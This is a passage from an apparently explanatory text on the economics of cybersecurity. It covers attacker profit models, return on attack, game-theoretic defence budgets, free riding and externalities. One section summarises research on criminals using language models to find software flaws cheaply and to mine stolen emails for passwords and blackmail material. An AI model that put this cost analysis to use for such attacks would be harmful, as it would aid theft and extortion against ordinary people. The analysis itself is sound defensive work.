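Here S is the breach probability, G is the price a buyer would pay, k is the cost of turning the loot into money, and w is the cost of labour and tools for one attempt. The total cost of an attempt is c = w + pf.

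In the customer-database example, a buyer would pay $300,000 and each attempt would cost the thief $20,000. Suppose $12,000 of this is labour and tools, and the other $8,000 is a 1% chance of a punishment the thief considers as bad as losing $800,000. The example ignored the cost of selling. A real thief may have to pay a broker and launder the money, and Schechter and Smith point out that every transaction carries its own risk. The table shows the thief's average profit per attempt with and without selling costs of $100,000.

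| Total defence spending | Chance of success | Profit without selling costs | Profit with selling costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| $40,000 | 20% | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| $80,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $0 |
| $120,000 | 5% | −$5,000 | −$10,000 |

If the thief also has to pay selling costs, a defence budget of $80,000 is enough to remove the thief's profit. Anyone who makes stolen records harder to sell therefore reduces what the firm must spend to make theft unprofitable.

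The threat of punishment can matter just as much. If the thief lives where no police force will pursue him, pf is zero and an attempt costs only $12,000. Against the $120,000 defence, and without selling costs, he expects to make $3,000 instead of losing $5,000. Schechter and Smith thought the "true challenge" for lawmakers was ensuring that thieves in other jurisdictions face any punishment at all.

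Becker also asked whether a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher sentence. A risk-neutral thief would consider a 1% chance of losing $800,000 and a 2% chance of losing $400,000 equally bad. A thief who dislikes risk would be deterred more by the larger loss, and one who enjoys risk by the more likely one. Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes across the American states, in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect, and he infers that offenders tend to like risk. However, offenders who give little thought to a distant prison sentence would produce the same pattern. The studies also cover crimes such as burglary and car theft in the 1960s or earlier, not computer intrusion.

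### Return on attack

A security manager can turn the thief's calculation into a ratio, much as ROSI does for the defender's. Cremonini and Martini (2005), in *Evaluating Information Security Investments from Attackers Perspective*, define the return on attack, or ROA, as

ROA = (GI / CA) × (1 − EFF)

where GI is the attacker's expected gain from a successful attack, CA the cost of achieving one before the new defence, and EFF the fraction of attacks that the defence stops. A defence that stops 75% of attacks forces the attacker to try four times as often for each success, so his gain per dollar falls to a quarter. In the symbols used for the customer database, with no selling costs, ROA is SG/c. A risk-neutral thief attacks when it is above 1.

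Cremonini and Martini compare two defences against amateur intruders who cost a firm $1,000 a year. One is to harden the operating systems, which means removing weak settings and unneeded functions. The other is software that detects intrusions. (Their text swaps the two prices, but their calculations use the ones below.)

| | Hardened systems | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $300 | $100 |
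| Attacks stopped | 75% | 33% |
| Defender's return on investment | 150% | 230% |
| Defender's net saving | $450 | $230 |
| ROA, if GI/CA is 10 | 2.5 | 6.7 |

Intrusion detection gives the defender a higher return on investment (ROSI), but hardening gives the attacker a lower ROA, which the defender also wants. The two measures conflict partly because of ROSI's known bias towards small budgets. Hardening also produces the larger net saving, which Cremonini and Martini do not calculate. However, ROA leaves out the cost of the defences. Since GI/CA is the same for every defence, ROA ranks them only by the fraction of attacks they stop.

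ROA is more useful for testing whether an attack pays than for ranking defences. In the example, neither defence brings ROA below 1, where an attack loses money. That would take a defence that stopped more than 90% of attacks. If GI/CA were 3 instead of 10, hardening would lower ROA to 0.75 and detection only to 2. Profit-seeking intruders would then leave the hardened firm alone, saving it the full $1,000 a year instead of $750. For the customer database, a budget of $80,000 has a higher ROSI than one of $120,000 (275% against 192%), but it leaves ROA at 1.5. The larger budget lowers ROA to 0.75, so the thief goes elsewhere.

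A defence's return on investment can also stay the same while the defence weakens. Cremonini and Martini imagine managers who relax the rules of a firewall, a filter on network traffic, because the rules get in the way of new services. The firewall now stops 45% of attacks instead of 90%, but its running cost has also halved, so its return on investment is unchanged. The attacker's return is now five and a half times as high. Adding hardened systems behind the firewall would have cut the attacker's return to a quarter of its level with the firewall alone, both before and after the change. But while the firewall still stopped 90% of attacks, those systems would have looked like a waste of money, with a return on investment of −75%.

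All these figures require an estimate of what an attack costs. The University of Innsbruck's *Measuring Return on Attack* project proposes estimating this cost from published prices for exploits, tools that take advantage of a particular software flaw. Defenders could then invest until an attack no longer pays, although irrational attackers complicate this, according to the project's description.

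### One exploit, many victims

A thief who buys an exploit can use it again. Schechter and Smith consider a flaw in a product that many organisations have installed. Each theft carries some probability, D, of revealing the flaw, after which the maker repairs it and the exploit stops working. On average the thief can then use the exploit 1/D times, so its total value to him is

(average profit from one theft) / D

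Suppose that each theft has a 60% chance of yielding $100,000 and a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $1,000,000. The average profit per theft is $50,000. If D is 10%, the thief can expect to use the exploit ten times, so it is worth $500,000. If the exploit costs $400,000, a firm with only $100,000 to steal can still be a target, because the thief can spread the cost over other victims.

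The defenders can reduce the exploit's value without catching anyone. If they double the chance of detecting the flaw to 20%, the exploit is worth $250,000. If they halve the chance that each theft succeeds, its value falls by 60%, to $200,000, because the risk of punishment stays the same. Schechter and Smith conclude that firms known for sharing information about attacks are less attractive targets, since a thief who robs them puts later income at risk.

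The formula assumes an unlimited supply of similar victims. With only three victims, the same exploit would be worth $135,500, so a profit-seeking attacker wouldn't pay $400,000 for it.

Some thieves attack many victims at once, before anyone can repair the flaw they exploit. In Schechter and Smith's model, each additional victim raises the chance that the thief loses everything, because the police trace him or the victims recover the loot. If each victim adds one percentage point to that risk and all hold the same amount, the thief maximises his expected proceeds by robbing 50 of them, which leaves him a 50% chance of keeping the loot. If each adds two points, he should stop at 25. Schechter and Smith recommend varied, customised defences because a thief who has beaten one standard product runs little extra risk by attacking the next firm that uses it.

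### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Cormac Herley, 2010) calls an attack scalable if its cost is almost the same however many people it reaches. The standard example is fraudulent email. Sending ten million messages costs hardly more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's talk. A targeted attack requires work on each victim, so it reaches far fewer people and has to earn much more from each.

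Herley argues that a targeted attacker needs wealth to be both concentrated and visible. Suppose an attack costs $50 a person, and one person in 10,000 has $100,000 to steal while the rest have nothing. An attacker who can't tell them apart would take an average of $10 a person even if every attack succeeded, and so would lose at least $40 on each attack. If she can identify the rich in advance, each attack brings in up to $100,000 for the same $50. If the same wealth were spread evenly, everyone would have $10 and no one would be worth attacking.

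This distinction helps to explain why most people with poor security come to no harm. The usual advice that a system is only as strong as its weakest point holds against someone determined to break into that particular system. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that a mass attacker instead faces the combined effort of the whole population, and needs a method that pays on average. Their example is a bank account that a thief could get into if he knew the name of the owner's dog. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this works for one account in 1,000 and that each such account holds $500. Across a million people, the thief would gain $500,000 but spend $2 million if each dog's name cost $2 to find out.

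Other people's accounts therefore protect the owner of the vulnerable one, but only until someone has a reason to choose her. This is why Herley's later paper, *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, limits the argument to for-profit crime against the general public and accepts the weakest-point model where the stakes call for high assurance.

### What criminals appear to do

Evidence from recorded attacks broadly fits this picture of attackers who avoid unnecessary expense. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) builds on earlier findings that mass attackers on the web use only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases, and attributes this to the high fixed cost of developing a new exploit. An old exploit costs little to maintain and keeps earning money until enough victims have patched their systems. The more a new exploit costs relative to the revenue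 from each infected machine, the longer a rational attacker waits before replacing the old one.

Allodi and colleagues tested this with records that the security company Symantec had gathered from more than a million computers, each tracked for up to three years. They checked whether the second attack in each successive pair used the same flaw as the first. Reusing the same flaw was the most common pattern in all four categories of software they examined. An attack on a new flaw became more likely than another on the old one only about 800 days after the first attack. They had also predicted that attackers would rarely use two different flaws in the same version of a program. This held for browser plug-ins, but the results for servers were mixed.

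The data have limits that favour the theory. Symantec's products recorded only attacks they could recognise, so new methods are probably missing, and the researchers collected the records in 2013. Allodi and colleagues also exclude the specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets, so their results describe attackers who want many victims and don't mind which.

Data on attackers' income is scarcer than records of their attacks. The Rustock botnet sent a huge volume of spam but earned a modest income, which suggests that a spam business can survive only while sending an additional message costs almost nothing.

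### Language models and the cost of crime

If the cost of a new exploit fell to zero, the attacker in Allodi and colleagues' model would no longer have a reason to wait. Large language models push costs in that direction. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe the value of an attack to a criminal as

(profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

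Criminals have concentrated on popular software because the cost of attacking a program doesn't shrink in proportion to its number of users. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. For the same reason, criminals treat all their victims alike. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, works on almost anyone, whereas finding the document a particular person would pay most to keep private used to take hours of human work.

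To measure some of these costs, Carlini and colleagues paid $270 to have a model examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three serious. That is $90 per serious flaw, or at least nine cents per user of the affected extension. The researchers judged that the method would probably not be profitable, because people still had to check all 54 reports by hand and the model couldn't yet build working attacks by itself. For comparison, they cited the average reward of $501 that companies with millions of users offered for reports of a similar kind of flaw.

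In their other main test, Carlini and colleagues examined what a criminal does after getting in. They used about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional search tool cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with a precision just below 70%. Language models cost between $60 and $100 to run and found over 600, with a precision above 95%. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the extra passwords would justify the expense if each were worth more than 40 cents. A more capable model could also infer from the tone and content of the emails that one employee was having an affair. Running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee.

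These prices are probably upper limits on what the same work costs now, because they date from May 2025 and newer models have overtaken the ones tested. Carlini and colleagues expected costs to fall. They found that GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 was at launch, at less than a hundredth of the price. If the cost of reading one person's email fell from $30 to 30 cents, a criminal could profitably search for blackmail material even if it yielded an average of only a dollar per person.

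Herley's targeted attacker had to know in advance which victims were worth the effort. A criminal with a cheap model can search everyone's files to find out, so having modest or hidden wealth protects people less than it did in 2010.

Carlini and colleagues add that a model's mistakes hardly matter to a criminal, since a 10% failure rate lowers the value of an attack by only 10%. Schechter and Smith's formula suggests that the loss can be larger, because a clumsy attempt may reveal the flaw to the defenders and so prevent every later theft. Cheaper models also don't remove the risks of collecting payment. Blackmailing 10,000 people still requires 10,000 transactions, any of which might help the police.

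### Buyers and other targets

The criminal in these models needs someone to pay him. A customer list has value because other firms or fraudsters will buy it. Ransomware is popular partly because attackers don't have to find a buyer and can sell the data back to its owner, but they profit only if enough owners pay. If, hypothetically, each intrusion cost $5,000 and the average ransom were $100,000, more than 5% of victims would have to pay. Good backups reduce the share who do, and criminals have responded by also threatening to publish the files. If no one dares to buy something and its owner won't pay to recover it, G is close to zero, and a thief who wants only money has no reason to steal it.

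A profit-seeking attacker also compares the target with others he could attack. If selling the data is free, an attack on the customer database behind $40,000 of defences earns $40,000 on average, but a thief who could make $50,000 from a neighbouring firm with the same effort will go there first. The firm can therefore protect itself by being less profitable to attack than its neighbours, even if an attack on it would still make money. Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2006), in *Understanding and influencing attackers' decisions*, find that a security measure has a stronger effect when attackers can compare targets and switch between them. This advantage largely disappears when only one or two organisations hold what the attacker wants, and the defender then has to make the attack itself unprofitable.

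Some attackers don't need a buyer or more than one target. Schechter and Smith note that a competitor may gain from the victim's losses and care about only one target, and that terrorists see a benefit in damage even if they steal nothing. A state that steals technology for its own use doesn't need a buyer either, so the technology's market price doesn't limit what the state will spend to steal it.

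## When attacker and defender respond to each other

The Gordon–Loeb model holds the attacker's behaviour fixed, while the thief's profit calculation holds the firm's defences fixed. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) combines the two. An earlier version of its model appeared in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*. The model is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. The firm spends z on defence, which lowers the chance that one attempt succeeds from v to s = S(z, v). The attacker then learns s, for instance by probing the system, and decides how many attempts to make. L now means the full cost of a breach, because the attacker's decision replaces the threat probability.

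### The attacker's choice

An attacker who makes y attempts at a cost of c each, and gains G from a breach, expects a profit of

G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy

The attempts are independent trials, like rolls of a die, so (1 − s)^y is the chance that they all fail. The first attempt adds sG to the expected proceeds. The second adds only s(1 − s)G, because it matters only if the first fails, and each later attempt adds less again. If y can vary smoothly, profit is highest where

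−ln(1 − s) × (1 − s)^y = c/G

The left side is largest when y is zero, where it equals −ln(1 − s). If even that is no more than c/G, no number of attempts pays. Solving for s gives the threshold below which the attacker stays away:

s_P = 1 − e^(−c/G)

In Ebel and Mitra's main example, a breach is worth $70,000 to the attacker and each attempt costs $3,500. The gain could therefore pay for at most 20 attempts, and the threshold is 4.9%. At that level, 20 attempts would produce slightly less than one success on average. (If attempts have to be whole, the first pays only when sG exceeds c, so the threshold is c/G, or exactly 5%.)

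Above the threshold, an attacker who makes the most profitable number of attempts breaches the system with probability

T*(s) = 1 − (c/G) / [−ln(1 − s)]

### The price of deterrence

Ebel and Mitra call the spending that brings s down to s_P the price of deterrence. For a Class I function, in which the breach probability falls as a power of spending, it is

z_P = (1/α) × [(v/s_P)^(1/β) − 1]

The potential loss L doesn't appear in this formula. It determines whether deterrence is worth paying for, but the cost of deterrence depends on the attacker's gain and costs, the initial vulnerability and the productivity of security spending. A larger gain for the attacker lowers the threshold and so raises the cost of deterrence.

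The main example sets L at $100,000, α at 0.0001 and β at 1.1. Deterrence then costs a firm with a vulnerability of 0.5 about $73,000, according to the formula. The one-sided Gordon–Loeb model, with the same constants and one certain attempt, gives an optimal budget of about $12,500. The table shows the outcomes at several budgets if the attacker responds as the two-sided model predicts.

| Defence spending | Chance one attempt succeeds | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
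|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 3.8 | 93% | $92,800 |
| $12,500 | 20% | 6.6 | 78% | $90,700 |
| $24,700 | 13% | 7.4 | 63% | $88,000 |
| $50,000 | 7% | 5.1 | 31% | $80,800 |
| $73,000 | 4.9% | 0 | 0% | $73,000 |

A firm that followed the one-sided model would spend $12,500 and expect a 20% chance of a breach. It would actually face a 78% chance, because the attacker would try six or seven times instead of once. The total cost keeps falling until the firm has spent $73,000, so the firm's best choice is to deter the attacker completely.

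As a system's defence gets stronger, the attacker first makes more attempts and then fewer. The attacker probably succeeds against a weak system within the first few tries, so further attempts add little. If the system is strong, each attempt is too unlikely to succeed to be worth its cost. The attacker tries most often in between, where an early attempt may well fail but another is still worth making. In this model the number of attempts never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of G/c, so the maximum in the example is 7.4. *Security Investment, Hacking, and Information Sharing between Firms and between Hackers* (Hausken, 2017) finds a similar pattern in a different model, with two firms and two hackers. Attack first rises and then falls as defence increases, and defence responds to attack in the same way.

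Ebel and Mitra's earlier paper suggests that moderate spending might raise the firm's expected loss by provoking more attempts. Under their formula, this can't happen if the number of attempts can vary continuously, because T* always falls as s falls, although the total of spending and expected loss can still rise. But it can happen if the attacker must make a whole number of attempts. If one attempt has a 95% chance of success, a second isn't worth $3,500, so the attacker tries once. If the firm lowers the chance to 94%, a second attempt becomes barely worth the cost, and the chance of a breach rises from 95% to 99.6%.

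Ebel and Mitra compare the rise and fall in attempts to the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which they conjecture followed the same course until the Soviet economy collapsed. The comparison is loose because each side in their model moves only once, so the table compares alternative budgets and doesn't describe an escalation over time.

### Everything, a little or nothing

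Ebel and Mitra show that, for a broad family of log-convex breach functions, the firm's best choice is to spend enough to deter attacks, spend a smaller amount and accept attacks, or spend nothing. A tiny change in the initial vulnerability can make the best budget jump from one of these options to another, whereas in both Gordon–Loeb classes the budget changes smoothly.

The jump occurs because the firm is choosing between separate low points on its cost curve. Full deterrence ends the attacks, so it costs only z_P. If the firm spends nothing, it bears an expected loss of LT*(v). As v rises, deterrence becomes steadily more expensive, while the expected loss from spending nothing can't exceed L, so at some level of vulnerability spending nothing becomes cheaper.

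In the main example, that happens at a vulnerability of about 0.65. The firm should spend about $95,000 on deterrence if its vulnerability is just below that level, and nothing if it is just above. At 0.8, deterrence would cost about $117,000, which is more than the breach would cost. Spending less than that doesn't help either. Spending $20,000 would cut the chance that one attempt succeeds from 80% to 24%, but the attacker would make about six attempts instead of about two. The chance of a breach would therefore fall only from 97% to 82%, and the total cost would rise from $96,900 to $101,700.

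Above a vulnerability of about 0.92, the firm should again spend something, but only about $220 at 0.95 and never more than about $630. These amounts also depend on treating the number of attempts as continuous, although the attacker makes only one or two in this range. In practice, the firm in this example should either deter the attacker completely or spend almost nothing.

The same thing happens with a Class II function, in which the breach probability falls exponentially with security spending. Ebel and Mitra set both the loss and the gain at $100,000 and the cost of an attempt at $10,000. The firm should then pay for deterrence up to a vulnerability of about 0.80 and spend nothing above it. Deterrence is much cheaper with this function for a moderately vulnerable system. At a vulnerability of 0.5, it costs about $23,900, compared with $17,900 in the one-sided model, so the gap between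 the two models depends heavily on the breach function.

Ebel and Mitra summarise the balance between the two sides in what they call the effective loss to gain ratio:

R = (L/d) / (G/c)

where d is the cost of one unit of defensive effort, set at $1 in their examples. The numerator is how much effort the firm's potential loss could pay for, and the denominator is how many attempts the attacker's gain could pay for. If R is large enough, deterrence is the best choice at every vulnerability.

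### Why the 37% ceiling disappears

Ebel and Mitra assume that S is log-convex, so the 37% ceiling holds in the one-sided model. In the main example, with a vulnerability of 0.5, the one-sided expected loss is $50,000 and the ceiling is about $18,400, while the price of deterrence is four times as high.

This is partly because vL no longer measures the expected loss. It assumes one attempt, but an attacker who can try repeatedly turns a 50% chance of success into a 93% chance of a breach, so a firm that spends nothing expects to lose $92,800. A firm will never spend more on defence than it would expect to lose by spending nothing, but that loss approaches L, the full cost of a breach, as T* approaches 1. The $95,000 budget at a vulnerability of about 0.65 is within 5% of L.

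Even so, $73,000 is 79% of $92,800, so the ceiling also fails against the corrected expected loss. The firm's decision now depends on T*, the chance of a breach after the attacker has responded, rather than on S, and T* isn't log-convex as spending rises. The first $12,500 removes 16% of the risk, while the last $23,000 removes all that remains. T* reaches zero at a finite level of spending, as in Willemson's counterexample, but here it does so because the attacker gives up, even though the system can still be breached.

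Ebel and Mitra conclude that the one-sided model generally underestimates what a firm needs to spend. In their examples, this holds across broad ranges of vulnerability, but not all. At a vulnerability of 0.8 in the main example, optimal spending is about $18,200 under the one-sided model and zero under theirs.

An attacker's response can also save the firm money. For the customer database, which is worth $300,000 to a thief who pays $20,000 per attempt, the threshold is about 6.4%. The firm reaches it by spending about $105,300, less than the $112,000 optimum in the one-sided model.

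### The advantage of moving first

Ebel and Mitra adapted their model from a problem in Danskin's *The Theory of Max-Min and its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems* (1967). In that problem, one side distributes anti-missile defences among its cities, and the other sees the distribution before allocating its missiles. Danskin's model has several types of weapon, and each weapon's chance of getting through rises with the number sent. Ebel and Mitra keep only one type of attempt and hold its chance of success constant, so their attacker can't overwhelm a defence by numbers.

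Danskin justified letting the second player see everything because systems such as Minuteman and Polaris missiles were too large to hide. Computer defences are easier to hide, which is a disadvantage for a firm trying to deter attackers. Suppose the firm in the main example spends $73,000, but the attacker still believes that each attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding. If the attacker plans the 3.8 attempts that would suit the old defences, the overall chance of success is about 17%. The firm has spent enough to deter an attacker who knew its defences, but it still faces an expected loss of about $17,000.

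Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, also found that the order of moves matters. They compared a firm that takes hackers' effort as given, as in ordinary risk management, with one that expects hackers to respond. The firm did best when it moved before the hacker. It did less well when both moved at once, but still better than under ordinary risk management, unless its estimate of the hacker's effort was nearly accurate. If the firm kept updating that estimate from experience, the gap between the two approaches narrowed over time.

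Ebel and Mitra's main example can illustrate these results. A firm that expects one attempt spends $12,500 but sees six or seven. It expects the same number in the next round and raises its spending to about $31,100. The attacker responds with about seven attempts, and after another round the budget settles near $31,700. Neither side then wants to change its choice, and the outcome is the same if both move at once. The firm's total cost is about $86,200 per round, less than the $90,700 it started with but well above the $73,000 it would pay by moving first.

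This firm never learns to deter attacks, because it always treats the latest number of attempts as fixed. If it saw no attempts, it would conclude that it needed no defence, and the attacks would return. Deterrence requires a firm to keep paying for protection even when no attacks happen, and to make sure attackers know that it does.

### Are attempts independent?

The model assumes that a second attempt has an independent chance of success. For the firm with a vulnerability of 0.5, this assumption accounts for nearly all the difference between $12,500 and $73,000. If every attempt instead relies on the same weakness, they all succeed or all fail, so the first attempt shows the attacker whether others would work and there is no reason to make a second. The one-sided model then applies again, unless the firm pays for deterrence. Spending $12,500 leaves the firm with a total cost of about $33,000,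 while deterrence would cost over $71,000, so it should accept the risk of attack.

Ebel and Mitra's formula also understates what a persistent attacker can do if attempts are independent. It assumes the attacker chooses the number of attempts in advance and pays for all of them, even if the first succeeds. An attacker who can stop after a success and has no deadline should keep trying as long as sG exceeds c, and will eventually get in. A defence that leaves sG above c therefore only delays the attacker. Delay has no value in a one-period model, so the firm's choice is between full deterrence and no defence.

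Detection pushes the other way. If each failed attempt has a probability q of leading the firm to discover the attacker and shut them out for good, the chance of an eventual breach is

s / [s + q(1 − s)]

With q at 50%, a defence budget of $12,500 would keep the chance of a breach to about 34%, even against an attacker who never gives up voluntarily. The best budget in the main example would be about $17,000, again far less than deterrence would cost. The case for paying for deterrence is therefore strongest where an attacker can fail many times without the firm noticing or learning anything.

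Attackers can learn too. *Information Security Investment When Hackers Disseminate Knowledge* criticises static games for ignoring changes in risk over time, and models a population of hackers who share what they know. In that model, the firm invests most when it moves first, while the hacker invests most when both move at once, as in the worked example. If shared knowledge raises s from one month to the next, a budget that deters attackers now may not be enough later.

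### Costs and gains

Ebel and Mitra assume that ten attempts cost ten times as much as one, but they acknowledge that real attacks may have large fixed costs. Such costs can greatly reduce the defence budget needed to deter an attacker. Suppose the attacker in the main example must first spend $20,000 studying the firm and building tools, and each attempt then costs $3,500 as before. The attack is now worthwhile only if the expected profit from the attempts exceeds $20,000. A defence budget of about $23,100 is enough to prevent that, less than a third of the amount needed without the fixed cost. At that point, the attacker would go from about seven attempts to none instead of tapering off.

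This reduction holds only if the attacker has to recover the whole $20,000 from one firm. If the attacker can reuse the tools on other victims, as in Schechter and Smith's model, the price of deterrence rises back towards $73,000.

The firm also has to know G and c. If attempts cost the attacker $2,800 instead of $3,500, spending $73,000 no longer deters the attacker, who makes four or five attempts and has a 20% chance of success. In general, if c/G is x% lower than the firm believed, the chance of a breach is x%. Deterrence would have taken about $91,200. Compared with spending that amount, the mistake raises the firm's average total cost by only about $1,800, but it leaves the firm exposed to a loss it had paid to avoid. If attempts cost $4,200, about $60,600 would have been enough for deterrence, and the firm has wasted $12,400.

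A firm may also face several kinds of attacker. To deter them all, it has to spend enough to deter the one with the highest ratio of gain to cost. The same defence will deter the rest, provided that they are no better at breaking in.

Ebel and Mitra note that attackers and defenders each have a reason to mislead the other about losses and gains, since decisions on both sides depend on these estimates. A firm could spend less on deterring attackers if it convinced them that its data were worth little. Ebel and Mitra leave such deception to later work, along with risk-averse defenders and attackers who may not act rationally. For such attackers, they suggest planning for the worst case instead of the average.

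## Why firms spend too little when others bear the harm

Even a firm that predicts an attacker's response perfectly will choose the budget that is best for itself. This private optimum leaves out the harm a breach does to customers, suppliers and strangers. The social optimum is the budget that minimises defence spending plus everyone's expected losses, and it is usually higher than the private one.

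### Harm that falls on other people

British banks grew careless about cash-machine fraud because their customers paid for it. In early 2000, attackers overwhelmed several well-known websites with traffic from other people's hijacked computers, whose owners likewise lost little by leaving them insecure. Anderson reports Varian's observation that people might happily pay $100 for software to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a survey.

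Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, give medical records as another example. Hospital directors and insurers buy the record systems, and they care more about costs and account management than about patients' privacy. Moore and Anderson (2011) point out that banks encourage customers to bank online because it saves money on branches, even though customers bear part of the resulting fraud losses. Software companies competing to dominate a market need other developers to write programs for their product. Strict security makes that work harder, so the companies release the product early and leave users to deal with the flaws.

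### Free riding

Security often depends on several firms' efforts, which gives each firm a reason to rely on the others. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases. In the total effort case, reliability depends on everyone's combined effort. In the weakest link case, it depends on whoever does the least, and in the best shot case, it depends on whoever does the most. Anderson and Moore compare these, in order, to a medieval city facing a war of attrition, a siege in which each family guards its own stretch of wall, and single combat between champions.

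In an invented example, firms A and B share a system that has a 50% chance of failing if neither spends anything. A failure would cost A $800,000 and B $400,000. Spending lowers the chance of failure as in the earlier Class I examples, with β = 1 and α = 0.00001.

| What reliability depends on | What the firms choose separately | What would be best for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A spends $100,000, B nothing | $144,949 in total |
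| Weakest link | At most $41,421 each | $73,205 each |
| Best shot | Either A spends $100,000 or B spends $41,421 | One firm spends $144,949 |

Suppose firm A has more to lose than firm B. If security depends on their total effort, A pays for all of it and B spends nothing. If it depends on the weakest link, the firm that does less, A spends no more than B because the extra would gain it nothing. If it depends on the best shot, the firm that does more, A may leave all the spending to B, although B will spend less than half as much as A would.

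Anderson and Moore add that as more people join a system, it becomes more reliable if its reliability depends on total effort, and less reliable if it depends on the weakest link. They put testing in the first category because every tester may find a flaw that others missed, and programming in the second because one careless programmer can create a vulnerability. They advise software companies to hire more testers and fewer but better programmers.

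### Interdependent security

A firm's defences are also worth less if an attacker can reach it through someone else. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with airlines, which can screen the bags they check in but may still load a bomb that another airline missed. In December 1988 a bomb checked in at Malta passed through Frankfurt to London, where it was transferred to Pan Am flight 103 and destroyed the plane over Lockerbie. An attacker can move through connected computer networks in much the same way.

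In Kunreuther and Heal's example with two firms, a breach costs a firm 1,000. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a breach that starts in its own systems and a 10% chance of passing one to the other firm. Protection costs 185 and removes both risks, but it can't stop a breach that arrives from the other firm. The table gives each firm's average cost.

| | B invests | B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
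| **A invests** | A: 185, B: 185 | A: 285, B: 200 |
| **A does not invest** | A: 200, B: 285 | A: 280, B: 280 |

(The figure of 280 is 200 for the firm's own risk plus 80% of 100 for its neighbour's, because a second breach does no further damage.)

If B invests, A should invest too, since that costs it 185 rather than 200. If B doesn't invest, neither should A, since investing would raise its cost from 280 to 285. Both firms may therefore end up investing, or neither may. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its decision alone. The two firms' combined cost is 560 if neither invests and 370 if both do.

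A subsidy of slightly more than 5 would make protection worthwhile for A whatever B did, and B would then invest without one. Kunreuther and Heal call this tipping. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends their analysis to firms that differ from one another.

If protection cost 250 instead of 185, each firm would prefer to stay unprotected whatever it expected the other to do. Even if the other invested, staying unprotected would cost the firm 200, which is less than the 250 for protection. Both firms would therefore stay unprotected at a cost of 280 each, although both would be better off paying 250. A promise to invest wouldn't help, since each firm would gain by breaking it. The firms would need a binding rule, a larger subsidy or a duty to pay for the breaches they pass on.

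The number of firms matters more on computer networks than in air travel because an infected computer can attack every other machine, while a bomb can reach only one other airline. The risk of contagion between airlines therefore stays at about 10% however many there are. If each unprotected machine has a 10% chance of infecting any given neighbour, protection is worth up to 180 to an owner with one unprotected neighbour, about 70 with ten, and about 24 with twenty. The incentive to protect one more machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

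This helps explain why better technology can go unused. In 2006 Anderson and Moore observed that it was difficult to get people to adopt existing, more secure versions of the internet's addressing and routing systems. By contrast, SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely, had spread because a firm could benefit from it without waiting for others to adopt it.

### External losses in the Gordon–Loeb model

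In 2015 Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou put a figure on underinvestment in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. As *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains, they split the total social loss from a breach into the firm's private loss, L_P, and the external loss to other firms and individuals, L_E. The social optimum z_SC then satisfies the usual condition with the two losses added together:

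−S_z(z_SC, v)(L_P + L_E) = 1

The earlier Class I example had a vulnerability of 0.5 and a private loss of $400,000. Suppose a breach would also cost outsiders $400,000.

| | Private optimum | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending | $41,421 | $100,000 |
| Chance of a breach | 35.4% | 25% |
| Firm's expected loss | $141,421 | $100,000 |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $141,421 | $100,000 |
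| Total cost to everyone | $324,264 | $300,000 |

Moving to the social optimum would leave the firm about $17,200 worse off and outsiders about $41,400 better off. The firm has no reason to do this on its own, but outsiders could compensate it and still come out ahead. The gap between the firm's spending and the social optimum widens as outsiders' share of the harm grows, and that share could be very large if someone misused stolen model weights. If outsiders would lose nine times as much as the firm, the socially optimal spending would be about $347,000, more than eight times what the firm would choose.

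Gordon and his co-authors concluded that external losses raise the socially optimal budget by no more than 37% of the expected external loss. The example fits this limit, because the increase of $58,579 is 29% of the expected external loss of $200,000. However, the claim fails for some firms. If the private loss is only $200,000, the firm's first dollar of defence saves exactly one dollar, so it should spend nothing. An external loss of $100,000 then adds $50,000 to the expected loss and raises the socially optimal budget from zero to $22,474, which is 45% of the added expected loss.

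The increase can be larger on the halving curve, where every $40,000 spent halves the chance of a breach. A firm with a private expected loss of $57,700 should spend nothing. If outsiders expect to lose another $10,000, the socially optimal spending rises to about $9,200, which is 92% of the external loss.

For log-convex breach functions, the 1/e rule caps the socially optimal budget at about 37% of the total expected loss, private and external. An external loss therefore raises the cap by about 37% of its expected value. The optimal budget itself can rise by more than that if it starts far below the cap, especially when the firm's private loss is almost large enough to justify spending anything. With the constants in the Class I example, the optimal budget rises by at most 37% of the expected external loss for every firm whose private expected loss is above about $185,000.

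The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), accepted the general argument that externalities may make it rational for private firms to underinvest in cybersecurity. How much a particular firm underinvests depends on the losses to others, which are harder to estimate than the firm's own.

### When defence pushes attackers onto others

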